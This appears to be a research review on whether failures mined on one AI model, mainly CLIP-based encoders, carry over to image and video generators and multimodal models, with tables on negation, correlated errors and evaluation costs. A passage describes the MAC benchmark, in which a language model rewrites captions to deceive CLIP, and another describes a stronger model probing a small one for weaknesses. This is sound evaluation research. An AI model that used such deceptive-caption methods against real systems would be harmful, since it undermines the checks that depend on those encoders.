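Both groups tested encoders they had developed themselves, and the automatic judges are also a concern. Park and colleagues used mPLUG, which agreed poorly with people (kappa 0.16) when Elfatairy and colleagues later compared them on 600 images. However, random judging errors would tend to hide a difference between encoders rather than create one of 15 points. Cai and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and found a gain of similar size. But GPT-4o had also written their test prompts and the sentence patterns for their training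 captions, so the test may have favored their encoder.

#### Do better encoders give better pictures?

Cai and colleagues also compared five versions of a smaller CLIP text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its vectors have the wrong size for this generator, so they trained a small adapter for each version. In the table, the matching score is the share of images for which the encoder chose correctly between a statement that something is present and a statement that it is absent:

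| Text encoder | Matching score | Correct pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 65.16% | 28.25% |
| NegCLIP | 73.22% | 33.85% |
| CoN-CLIP | 74.15% | 24.05% |
| CLIP trained on CC12M-NegFull | 76.21% | 36.95% |
| TNG-CLIP | 81.64% | 41.70% |

Apart from CoN-CLIP, the encoders that handled negation better also led to better pictures, as we would expect if the encoder matters. CoN-CLIP did better than ordinary CLIP at matching but made the pictures worse. On another test, it chose the right caption only 0.05% of the time when that caption contained no negation, so it had probably learned to prefer negated captions in general.

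With a full-sized CoN-CLIP encoder, the pictures left out the unwanted thing more often than before, but they also left out more of the requested content. This happened to some extent with TNG-CLIP too. A test that checked only for the unwanted thing would have made both encoders look better than they are.

#### The same encoder on NegT2IBench

Elfatairy and colleagues put NegationCLIP into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ran it on NegT2IBench. Overall accuracy rose from 14.5% to 14.9%, less than the 0.7 points by which scores vary through chance. Accuracy also hardly changed on prompts with a single negated statement, going from 44.1% to 44.3% despite plenty of room to improve. Those prompts are a useful check because much of the benchmark is too hard for Stable Diffusion 1.5 even without negation, so an improvement might not show in the overall score.

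The comparison isn't quite fair because the two versions ran with different guidance scales, 9.0 for the original encoder and 7.5 for NegationCLIP. The guidance scale controls how strongly the prompt influences the image. Elfatairy and colleagues therefore call the result suggestive rather than a causal test.

The type of negation probably explains part of the contrast with the developers' results. Of the 229,000 pairs used to train NegationCLIP, 147,000 concern objects that are absent from the image, but NegT2IBench negates only attributes and relations. NegationCLIP's other 82,000 pairs include negated attributes and actions, but perhaps not in forms like "a non-red cup".

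A swap can also fail to help even when the old encoder was at fault, because Stable Diffusion's denoiser was trained on the original encoder's vectors. If a new encoder marks "non-red" in a way that was absent from that training, the mark may have no effect on the image. A gain after a swap is therefore good evidence that the old encoder caused failures, but the lack of a gain is only weak evidence that it didn't. Training the generator together with the new encoder would be a fairer test. The experiment with a counting-aware CLIP did this for Imagen, and accuracy on counts roughly doubled.

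### When the encoder passes its failure on

An encoder is most likely to pass on a failure to a system that reads only the mined vector. Shap-E comes closest to this among the systems discussed here. SDXL is less exposed because it also reads token vectors, and LLaVA-1.5 doesn't read that vector. Adding a second, different encoder gives a system another way to recover the missing detail, but LLaVA's results with DINOv2 show that the system may not learn to use it.

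A system that uses CLIP can also fail on the same prompts as CLIP without CLIP causing the failure. Stable Diffusion 1.5 receives different vectors from its CLIP text encoder for "a sky with clouds" and "a sky without clouds", but if its training images rarely depended on that difference, the denoiser would have learned little about how to use it. The encoder and the denoiser would then fail on the same prompts because of similar gaps in their training, and replacing only the encoder would help only a little.

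To separate these cases, an evaluator could train a small classifier on the same vectors that the generator reads, for example to tell "with" from "without" in captions about many different subjects. If the classifier fails on new captions, the encoder has probably lost the distinction or made it very hard to find. If it succeeds on pairs that the generator gets wrong, the fault lies in how the generator uses the vectors, and retraining the generator would help more than replacing its encoder.

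## Why do models with no shared component fail on the same inputs?

Models from different companies share more errors than chance would produce, but existing studies don't establish why. Similar training data is a plausible cause with some experimental support. But some questions are harder for every model, and that alone could produce about as much overlap as researchers have measured.

### Three models and 17,056 questions

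Hou and colleagues gave GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 4.5 Haiku 17,056 questions from A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday photographs. The models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and presumably share no trained component. The Jaccard overlap between two models' errors ranged from 0.32 to 0.37 across the pairs.

On a separate set of 1,145 A-OKVQA questions, the three models got between 16% and 22% wrong. If errors at those rates were independent, the overlap would be about 0.10, so the measured overlap is roughly 2.5 to 3.3 times what chance would produce. The true ratio may be somewhat higher, because the measured overlap counts only questions that a model got wrong in all three tries. Such errors are rarer, so fewer of them would overlap by chance.

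That is clearly above chance, but it doesn't require any connection between the models. In the earlier invented example, two unconnected models tested on a mix of hard and easy inputs had an overlap of 0.30 and a lift of 2.9.

#### Do the models fail for the same reason?

Hou and colleagues had GPT-5 assign each error to one of 12 types, such as counting, spatial relations or missing knowledge. When two models both failed on a question, their errors were assigned the same type 71% to 76% of the time.

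If all 12 labels were equally common, unrelated labels would match 8% of the time. Hou and colleagues don't report how common each label was, and a few dominant labels would raise that figure. For example, if one label covered 60% of the shared errors, another covered 20% and the other ten split the rest evenly, chance agreement would be 40%. Chance agreement would reach 71% only if a single label covered more than four fifths of the errors. This seems unlikely, because when the researchers trained a classifier to predict the label from the image and question, its first guess was right for only 50% to 66% of errors. Always guessing such a dominant label would have been right more often. This is only rough evidence, because they trained the classifier to give extra weight to rare labels.

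A more serious problem is that the labels depend partly on the question. Almost any wrong answer to "how many dogs are there?" is a counting error, so two models can get the same label after going wrong in different ways. The researchers could check this by having GPT-5 label randomly chosen wrong options, with reasoning written to fit them. If those labels also matched about 70% of the time, the agreement would not be evidence that the models fail in similar ways, because the questions alone could produce it.

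The specific wrong answers that the models chose are better evidence. Hou and colleagues also trained a small open model, based on Qwen3-VL-4B, to write hints for the other three models. On the A-OKVQA questions that the small model got wrong, the other three got 37% to 43% wrong without hints, about twice their usual rate. Between 60% and 65% of those wrong answers matched the small model's, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On two other four-option tests, 64% to 74% matched. The small model had learned partly from how the other three reacted to its hints, which may have made its choices more like theirs.

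#### Wrong answer keys

Some shared errors may be correct answers that the test marks as wrong. On a question about what vehicle a man is riding, GPT-5 Nano chose "bike" because it took the vehicle for a quad bike, but the official answer is "tractor". After receiving a hint, it switched to "tractor", partly because the vehicle had handlebars.

Hou and colleagues don't report checking the official answers for errors. Their figures imply that each pair of models shares errors on roughly 8% to 11% of questions. If the official answer were wrong or debatable for just 2% of questions, and both models were always marked wrong on those, they would make up about a fifth to a quarter of the shared errors.

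#### Small models and their larger relatives

The three models are the cheap, small versions in their product lines. Hou and colleagues also tested a larger model from each company on the 1,145 questions. The last column shows the largest possible share of the smaller model's errors that could recur in the larger one:

| Smaller and larger model | Smaller model's errors | Larger model's errors | Could recur, at most |
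|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku and Opus | 21.8% | 9.0% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Flash | 17.1% | 8.1% | 47% |
| GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5.2 | 15.6% | 9.8% | 63% |

For Claude and Gemini, the larger model avoids more than half of the smaller model's errors. The three larger models might still share most of their remaining errors with each other, but the study doesn't report that overlap.

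### Do better models share more errors?

Researchers have measured this on a much larger scale in text-only language models. Much of their work grew out of concern about algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same model and therefore make the same mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) studied the related component-sharing hypothesis, that models with parts in common are more likely to produce similar outputs.

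*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined this hypothesis with answers from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford:

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected from random choice | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Increase for models from the same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
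| Increase for models with the same base architecture | 7.6 points | not available |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture make more similar errors, as the hypothesis predicts. But these effects are small compared with the gap between the average pair's error similarity and the similarity expected from random choice. The analysis also doesn't measure shared training data, so it can't separate the effect of shared data from that of a shared base model.

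It can also be hard to know whether two models have anything in common. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. The researchers knew of no public information connecting the two models, but a match that close is hard to explain without a connection.

More accurate models made more similar errors. On HELM, the researchers' regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and 74% of the time if each model is one standard deviation more accurate. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the predicted rate rises only from 40% to 45%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, which uses a different measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

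Wrong answer keys could produce this trend even if better models' real mistakes were no more alike. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of questions, where every competent model chooses the answer that is actually right, and that when two models both make a real mistake, they choose the same wrong option half the time. Two weak models that both make real mistakes on 15% of questions will match on 58% of their shared "errors". Two strong models that both make real mistakes on only 3% will match on 75%, because wrong answer keys account for more of their shared errors. Very tempting wrong options could have a similar effect, and the researchers acknowledge that more accurate models may tend to choose wrong answers that are closer to correct.

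They also simulated the effect on hiring, with 20 language models rating 60 résumés. Each of 20 firms interviewed its top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms chose independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, they would interview the same people and exclude the other 75%. Mixing models therefore helped a great deal, but the decisions were still far from independent. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

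### Similar training data

If many developers collect data from the same public web, their training sets will lack examples of the same things. In *Failure Atlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed attempt to link image generators' failures to missing data. They combined 758 objects with 437 attributes, such as colours and materials, and generated 25 images for each prompt they tested. A vision-language model checked the images, and a prompt counted as a failure if fewer than 80% of the checks succeeded.

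When the prompt named only an object, Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed on 162 of the 758 objects, and SDXL Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, failed on 91 of the same 758. Chen and colleagues don't report how many objects both generators failed on, though they could easily count them. The number would be about 19 if the failures were independent, and 91 if Stable Diffusion 1.5 also failed on every object that SDXL Turbo did.

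They looked for a link between failures and training data only for Stable Diffusion 1.5. In a sample of a million captions from its training set, LAION-2B, the objects and attributes the model handled badly were rarer than average. Many of the failing objects also appeared less often than a set fraction of the average, but this is weak evidence on its own. A few very common words raise the average, so most objects probably fall below it whether they fail or not.

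Rarity also doesn't explain some failures. Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed on "badminton" and "sensor", although both words are fairly common in its training captions. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo often drew a red tomato when asked for a pink one, although it could draw tomatoes in other unusual colours, such as purple. SDXL Turbo drew a paper airplane when asked for a paper helicopter, as we would expect if a generator defaults to what its training images usually show.

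*Failure Atlas* gives some evidence that missing data causes failures in one generator, but none that it causes two generators to fail together. Even if the two generators' failures overlapped heavily, the cause would be unclear, because both contain CLIP's original text encoder and the same model judged their images.

Image classifiers provide better evidence about the effect of shared data. Wiles and colleagues found that two classifiers with different architectures but the same pretraining images made more similar errors than two with the same architecture but different pretraining images. We can't make this comparison for the closed models that Hou and colleagues tested unless we know what their developers trained them on.

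### Similar training objectives

Contrastive training, the method used to train CLIP, does little to teach an encoder to distinguish captions that seldom appear in the same batch, such as those that differ only in word order, negation or quantifiers. This is true of every encoder trained this way, even when the network and data are different.

The ten CLIP-type encoders tested in *Eyes Wide Shut?* fit this explanation, because all of them did badly on several of the same visual patterns. But the captions used in contrastive training may contribute more to these failures than the contrastive method itself. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study in which Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that vision-language models can treat a caption as an unordered bag of words, and proposed another contrastive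 method to reduce the problem. If that method works, a contrastive objective can teach word order when the training includes the right comparisons, and this explanation becomes hard to separate from the one about data.

Contrastive training also can't explain why the failures occur in models trained without it. Tong and colleagues found negation and role reversal among the failures they mined from T5, which learned only from text. Language models share the objective of predicting text, but that wouldn't explain why such a different objective leads to the same weakness as contrastive training.

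### A mismatch between images and words

Gideoni and colleagues propose that many failures arise because images and words relate concepts to each other in different ways. If two pictures look almost the same but need very different descriptions, the adapter in a multimodal model will have trouble translating them for the language model, whichever encoder the developer chose. They argue that the mismatch comes from the data itself, so larger models won't remove it. Their argument contradicts a strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that sufficiently well-trained models converge on equivalent representations.

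#### When can a linear map translate?

Let v_i be the vector for concept i in one model, and w_i the vector for the same concept in another. Gideoni and colleagues prove that a linear map T with T(v_i) = w_i for every concept exists exactly when

Σ a_i v_i = 0 implies Σ a_i w_i = 0

for every choice of numbers a_i. For example, suppose that in the first model the vector for "zebra" is the sum of the vectors for "horse" and "stripes". A linear map preserves sums, so it can translate all three concepts correctly only if the same sum holds in the second model. Analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman" are relations of this kind, with king − queen − man + woman = 0.

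To test whether concepts have the same relations in images as in words, the researchers collected pictures for 746 concepts that appear in 15,455 analogies. Given three of the four concepts in an analogy, every text model ranked the fourth among its top ten candidates more than 75% of the time, while every vision model did so less than 45% of the time.

This result has less bearing on multimodal language models than it seems. Analogies that hold for text but not for images rule out an exact linear map from text to images. An adapter like LLaVA's maps images to text, and only relations that hold for images but not for text could rule out an exact linear map in that direction. The concepts also include "unreasonable" and "smartest", which no photograph shows clearly.

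A second test compared a vision model's similarity scores for pairs of photographs with a text model's scores for their captions. With the typical difference between two text models set to 1, the difference between two vision models was 1.3, and the difference between a vision model and a text model was 3.3. But the two models in each same-type pair were different sizes of one design, so they were bound to be similar. The difference between the vision model DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder was 10.9, even though both process images. This measure therefore seems to depend more on how a model was trained than on whether it processes images or words.

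#### Leaving out the zebras

A more convincing experiment involved training models without certain concepts. Gideoni and colleagues removed every image–text pair they could find that mentioned or showed a zebra, a pizza, a toothbrush or one of several other things. The image encoder had already learned to recognise these things from labelled photographs, and the language model could answer questions about them. These are the shares of test images for which the combined model named or matched the right concept:

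| System | Trained without the concept | Trained on all the data |
|---|---|---|
| Small retrieval model | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Small captioning model | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with an image-only encoder | 21.5% | 87.3% |

LLaVA, trained on paired data filtered to exclude zebras, described a zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe". It evidently received information about the stripes but couldn't connect the picture with the right word. The researchers suspect that some zebra examples slipped through the filter, which may explain why LLaVA did better than the small models.

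This experiment shows that an adapter doesn't automatically generalise to concepts missing from its training. It supports the shared-data explanation just as well, because if two developers' image–text data both lacked zebras, their models would share the same failure.

#### Thirty-seven versions of LLaVA

Gideoni and colleagues also trained 37 LLaVA models that differed only in their image encoders. For each encoder, they measured how often things close together in its representation are also close together in the language model's. Models whose encoders were better aligned with the language model tended to score higher on four tests of simple visual failures, including MMVP and a test of counting the legs on altered animals. On two tests that require more reasoning, the correlation was close to zero.

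The 37 encoders aren't independent, since 26 are further-trained versions of 11 standard ones. Some of those 26 specialise in narrow tasks such as reading chest X-rays or detecting watermarks. That training may have damaged their general vision, which would lower both their alignment and their scores.

The reasoning tests were meant to rule out this kind of explanation, but they may not. If all 37 models did little better than guessing on them, the correlation would be near zero however much the encoders differed in quality. Ordinary questions about photographs would be a better control. If alignment predicted accuracy on those just as well, it would probably be a sign of general quality rather than a specific cause of the simple failures.

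The encoders also differ in their training objectives. CLIP-type encoders learned from captions, while many of the others didn't, so the results can't separate the effect of alignment from that of the objective. Gideoni and colleagues say they haven't shown that improving alignment reduces failures. A mismatch between images and words can't fully explain shared errors, because text-only language models also share errors.

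### Inputs that are hard for any model

The simplest explanation is that some questions are hard for every model, and Hou and colleagues' data supports it. They trained a small network to predict from the image and question whether each of their three models would fail. Given one question that a model got wrong and one that it didn't, the network assigned the first a higher risk of failure about 80% of the time. A single network for all three models did about as well as a separate one for each, so much of what makes a question hard seems to be common to all three.

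But the network took as input Qwen3-VL-4B's internal representation of each question and measures of that model's uncertainty. A question that is hard for Qwen may be hard for the others because it is difficult in itself, or because all four models were trained on similar data.

People answered nearly all the questions in *NaturalBench* and MMVP correctly, so the failures that models share on these tests are mostly not caused by questions that are hard for people too. Hou and colleagues give no comparable human score for A-OKVQA.

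The tests without images suggest one way models could share a difficulty that people don't have. Without the photograph, the three models answered about half of the A-OKVQA questions correctly, twice the rate expected from guessing, so they have learned useful associations about which answers are likely. Those associations can also mislead them. One photograph shows three people in casual clothes sitting in a fire department vehicle. Claude 4.5 Haiku called them firefighters, while the official answer is "visitors". Any model that has learned to associate fire engines with firefighters could make this mistake, so the difficulty may come from the training data.

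Difficulty also can't explain why models respond similarly to tasks that have no right answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* cites a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do. The models must therefore share some tendencies unrelated to difficulty.

### How to tell the explanations apart

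The 37 LLaVA models could already provide a useful test. They have the same language model, so what matters is whether some pairs share more errors than others. Two of the encoders are CLIP models trained on different data, one by OpenAI and one on a public collection called DataComp. Others, including DINO and MAE, learned from ImageNet with different objectives. Researchers could compare the error consistency of these pairs, choosing models with similar accuracy:

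| Main cause of shared failures | Pairs that should have the most similar errors |
|---|---|
| Training data | same images, different objectives |
| Training objective | same objective, different images |
| Mismatch between images and words | encoders that are badly aligned with language in the same places |
| Difficulty for any model | no kind of pair in particular |

An experiment that changes the data would be more conclusive. Researchers could train two models with different architectures and no shared components, removing captions that contain negation from the training data of both, one, or neither. If missing data causes shared failures, the models should fail on the same negated prompts much more often when both lack those captions. If they share failures just as often when both have the captions, the cause must be something else, such as the objective or the difficulty of negation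 itself.

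## How far can an evaluator rely on failures mined on another model?

Failures mined on another model can help an evaluator quickly find weaknesses in a new one, but they can't show that it has none. Their value depends on how expensive the new model is to query, how closely it resembles the original model, and whether the evaluator writes new inputs or only reruns the old ones.

### What reuse saves

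MultiMon's search doesn't generate any outputs and only has to encode each caption once with CLIP. Tong and colleagues reported in 2023 that some of the systems they tested took over a minute per output. At one minute each, generating videos for all 616,767 MS-COCO captions would have taken 428 days on one machine.

The saving is now easier to measure in dollars. *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash pricing* (Adi, 2026) puts Google's video generator at about $0.10 per second, and *AI Video Model Pricing (Aug 2026)* (invideo, 2026) lists starting rates between $0.05 and $0.13 per second for several others. At $0.10 per second, five-second clips for all those captions would cost about $308,000. But an evaluator could learn a lot from far fewer captions, and 300 clips would cost $150.

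Images cost much less. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list gives $30 per million output tokens for the newest image generators, so 300 images of 1,000 tokens each would cost $9. Judging them would probably cost more, since a person spending half a minute on each would need two and a half hours.

For models that answer in text, cost is little reason to reuse failures mined on another model. Hou and colleagues spent about $70 to run three small models three times each on 17,056 questions. At the prices they report, running the larger Claude 4.5 Opus once on the same questions would cost about $155.

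A better reason to use failures mined on another model is that developers of closed systems don't usually release embeddings, so an outsider can only mine such a system through its outputs. Existing failures can also be tested on a new model the day it comes out. Two of the systems that Tong and colleagues tested had come out within two weeks of the paper's writing.

Evaluators can also still run an openly released model such as CLIP and mine it again. By contrast, invideo gave 24 September 2026 as the end date for developers' access to OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, and OpenAI no longer lists a video generator.

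### What a borrowed list leaves out

A list of failures mined on one model can miss failures particular to another, as Tong and colleagues found when they mined T5. Even a list drawn up for the target model can be incomplete. In *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), a stronger model repeatedly probed a small multimodal model for weaknesses during its development. The developers started the search with a list of suspected failures, taken partly from an analysis of the small model's errors. Every item on the list was revised during the search, which also uncovered failures in categories the list didn't cover, including unnecessary refusals and gibberish arithmetic.

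The search method also affects which failures an evaluator finds. The questioner that Jain and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning exposed failures in 11 skills that none of the simpler methods explored. The simpler methods also searched the target directly, so the gap came from how they searched, not from reusing failures mined on another model.

Lists of mined failures also become outdated, as ImageNet-A has. If developers train on a published list, a new model may pass it and still fail on similar inputs.

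A mined set also doesn't show how often users will meet a failure. Suppose a generator fails on 80% of prompts with negation. If one user prompt in 1,000 contains negation, the failure affects 0.08% of requests. If one in 20 does, it affects 4%. The evaluator needs a sample of real prompts to find out how common negation is. Tong and colleagues point out that companies hosting a model can mine their users' actual queries, while outsiders must rely on public collections.

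### Captions written to deceive CLIP

*Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?* (Ahn, Yun and colleagues, 2025) measures how much less effective a search for failures is when it runs on a model other than the one being evaluated. Its benchmark, MAC, uses a language model to mislead an encoder by rewriting a photograph's caption so that the encoder scores the new version as a better match than the original. The rewritten captions are ordinary sentences.

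A rewrite succeeds if it passes four tests. The encoder must rate it closer to the photograph than the true caption, the true caption must not imply it, it must change only a few words, and it must follow the instructions. The language model, Llama-3.1-8B, first trained on its own successful rewrites. It then wrote four captions per photograph, and the researchers kept one that succeeded against the source encoder, or a random one if none did. They tested the kept captions on four encoders:

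| Encoder tested | Success with captions chosen on CLIP | Success with captions chosen on the tested encoder |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| SigLIP | 29.4% | 41.0% |
| NegCLIP | 25.4% | 40.8% |
| BLIP | 19.8% | 32.5% |

Captions chosen on CLIP succeeded against the other encoders 61% to 72% as often as captions chosen on those encoders themselves. An evaluator who reused the CLIP captions would find many failures, but fewer than by searching the target encoder directly with the same number of attempts.

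These percentages are shares of all photographs, including those for which no caption deceived CLIP, so they aren't transfer rates. The transfer rate from CLIP to SigLIP can't exceed 70%, because captions succeeded against CLIP for 42.1% of photographs and against SigLIP for only 29.4%.

Shared weaknesses also don't explain all of the apparent transfer. Three of the four tests don't depend on how the target encoder represents the photograph, so a caption that passes them for CLIP also passes them for SigLIP. Before the extra training, 28.5% of single rewrites deceived CLIP but only 6.9% passed all four tests, so the other three reject most of the captions that deceive it. Choosing captions that pass those three would therefore raise the success rate against any encoder. A useful control would choose captions by those three tests without using CLIP.

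Some successful deceptions may not be errors. One photograph shows a baby reaching for a laptop's keys, and Ahn and colleagues count a caption about the baby accidentally typing an email as a deception. The original caption doesn't imply that the baby is typing an email, but the baby could be. People largely agreed with the automated check of meaning, but they judged only 50 video captions.

NegCLIP is a version of CLIP trained further to notice word order. Captions chosen because CLIP failed on them worked less well against NegCLIP than against SigLIP, which isn't derived from CLIP. But searching for failures directly on NegCLIP succeeded almost as often as it did on CLIP. An evaluator who tested NegCLIP only on CLIP's failures would therefore have overestimated how much the extra training helped.

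### Hints learned from other models' errors

The best evidence that shared failures can be useful comes from the small model that Hou and colleagues trained to write hints for larger ones. The hint writer receives the image and the question, and points the larger model to relevant details without revealing the answer. For the photograph in which Claude 4.5 Haiku identified the people as firefighters, its hint was to check whether they wore uniforms or casual clothes.

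To create training examples, the researchers gave GPT-5 each question that one of three models had got wrong, along with the right answer and the model's mistake, and had it write a hint. They kept the hint only if it led that model to the right answer. They also included hints that left correct answers unchanged. They trained the hint writer to imitate these examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correcting errors and penalise it for turning correct answers into wrong ones.

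On A-OKVQA, hints raised the accuracy of the three models by 3.8 to 7.7 points. On three other benchmarks, without further training, they raised it by 3.3 to 11.5 points. Hou and colleagues then tried the same hint writer on six models that had played no part in its training:

| Model | A-OKVQA without hints | A-OKVQA with hints | Gain in points | Gain on RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 91.0% | 91.6% | 0.6 | 1.1 |
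| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.9% | 92.1% | 0.2 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.2% | 91.1% | 0.9 | 6.2 |
| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | 85.3% | 87.6% | 2.3 | not tested |
| Nova Pro | 83.8% | 85.0% | 1.2 | not tested |
| Inkling-Small | 70.4% | 85.9% | 15.5 | 6.4 |

On A-OKVQA, only the gains for Grok and Inkling-Small were statistically significant. On RealWorldQA, where the models had more room to improve, every gain except Claude's was significant.

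The gains were small even though the hints changed many answers. On A-OKVQA, hints corrected about 81 of Nova Pro's 186 errors but made about 67 of its 959 correct answers wrong. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, they corrected 26 answers and made 24 wrong. A more accurate model has more correct answers that a hint can spoil, so this use of shared failures also loses value as models improve.

Warning a model about common failures didn't reliably improve its accuracy. When Hou and colleagues put a checklist of all 12 failure types before every question, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gained 2.3 points, GPT-5 Nano gained 0.3 and Claude 4.5 Haiku lost 2.6. Hints written for a different image left all three models slightly below their normal accuracy. A failure category seems to help a model only when a person or another model works out how it applies to the specific question.

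The gains don't necessarily show that the models share failures. They probably don't come mainly from the hint writer learning how A-OKVQA's questions work and passing that on, because they carried over to other benchmarks. The researchers also trained the same small model to write A-OKVQA's official explanations instead of hints, and these changed accuracy by between −1.9 and +2.5 points. But good hints might help with any hard question, whether or not other models fail on it. Comparing how often hints corrected errors a new model shared with the three original models, and how often they corrected its other errors, would help settle this.

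### Testing a new model with borrowed categories

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new video generator ignores negation, a failure category mined on CLIP. Before seeing any of the generator's videos, the evaluator can use the category's description to write 300 new prompts about different subjects, such as "a shelf without books", and pair each with a control, such as "a shelf with books". A judge then sees the 600 videos in random order.

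If the generator fails on 60 of the negated prompts (20%) and 15 of the controls (5%), the difference is 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 20. That is good evidence that negation makes this generator fail more often, regardless of the results on CLIP.

The evaluator should check apparent failures before reporting them. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) tested multimodal models on edited images and reworded questions, and used another model to check whether each apparent failure was real. That model confirmed only 81.7% of them. Editing an input can accidentally change its correct answer, so the confirmed share may be higher for prompts written from scratch.

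If the generator never fails, the result depends heavily on the number of prompts. A generator with failure rate p passes n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Prompts, with no failures | Failure rate could still be | Cost at $0.50 per clip |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | $15 |
| 300 | 1.0% | $150 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $1,500 |

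Thirty prompts are enough for a first check for a serious weakness. A generator that fails 20% of the time would pass all 30 only about once in 800 tests. One that fails 5% of the time would pass all 30 about once in five tests, so a clean result doesn't rule out a failure that many users would notice.

Three complications make these bounds too optimistic:

- Repeated samples don't replace new prompts. Ten videos for each of 30 prompts also make 300 videos, but if failure depends mostly on the prompt, the bound for new prompts stays near 10%.
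- Judges miss failures. If they overlook one in five, the bound for 300 prompts rises from 1.0% to 1.2%.
- Testing many categories gives more chances to be wrong. For all of MultiMon's 14 categories to stay within their bounds with 95% confidence, the bound for 30 prompts each rises to about 17%.

The bounds also apply only to prompts like those the evaluator wrote. An evaluator who tests three hundred simple prompts about missing objects learns little about how the model handles "a non-red cup".

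### When to mine the target itself

An evaluator should mine failures on the target model itself if its outputs are cheap to generate, as they now are for most models that answer in text. Direct mining is also worth the expense when a missed failure could do serious harm, even if the target passes every test built from another model's failures. It matters most when the target's developers may have trained on those failures, as the NegCLIP result suggests.

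A list of failures mined on one model will miss any that arise in components the model lacks. For example, mining CLIP's text encoder can reveal that a video generator ignores "at rest", but not that the objects it generates change colour halfway through a video.

A target that behaves unlike earlier models also needs its own search for failures. *Anchor Points* (2023) offers a way to check for this in language models with only a few questions. It predicted a new model's answers from those of the earlier model that agreed with it most on those questions. Ten random questions were enough to choose an earlier model that predicted almost as well as the best one available. Predictions based on several earlier models were less accurate for unusual targets, and worked best when those models came from different families. But two models that agree on most questions may still not share failures. *Benchmark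 Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) adapts a related method to cases where the earlier models answered different questions, but it predicts overall scores, not which inputs will fail.

Failure categories mined on another model can still give a direct search of the target a starting point, as the suspected failures did for *VisionPsy-Nano*. The search should be able to drop those categories and pursue other failures it finds. The evaluator then has to write fresh prompts and controls for each new category to measure how often the target fails.
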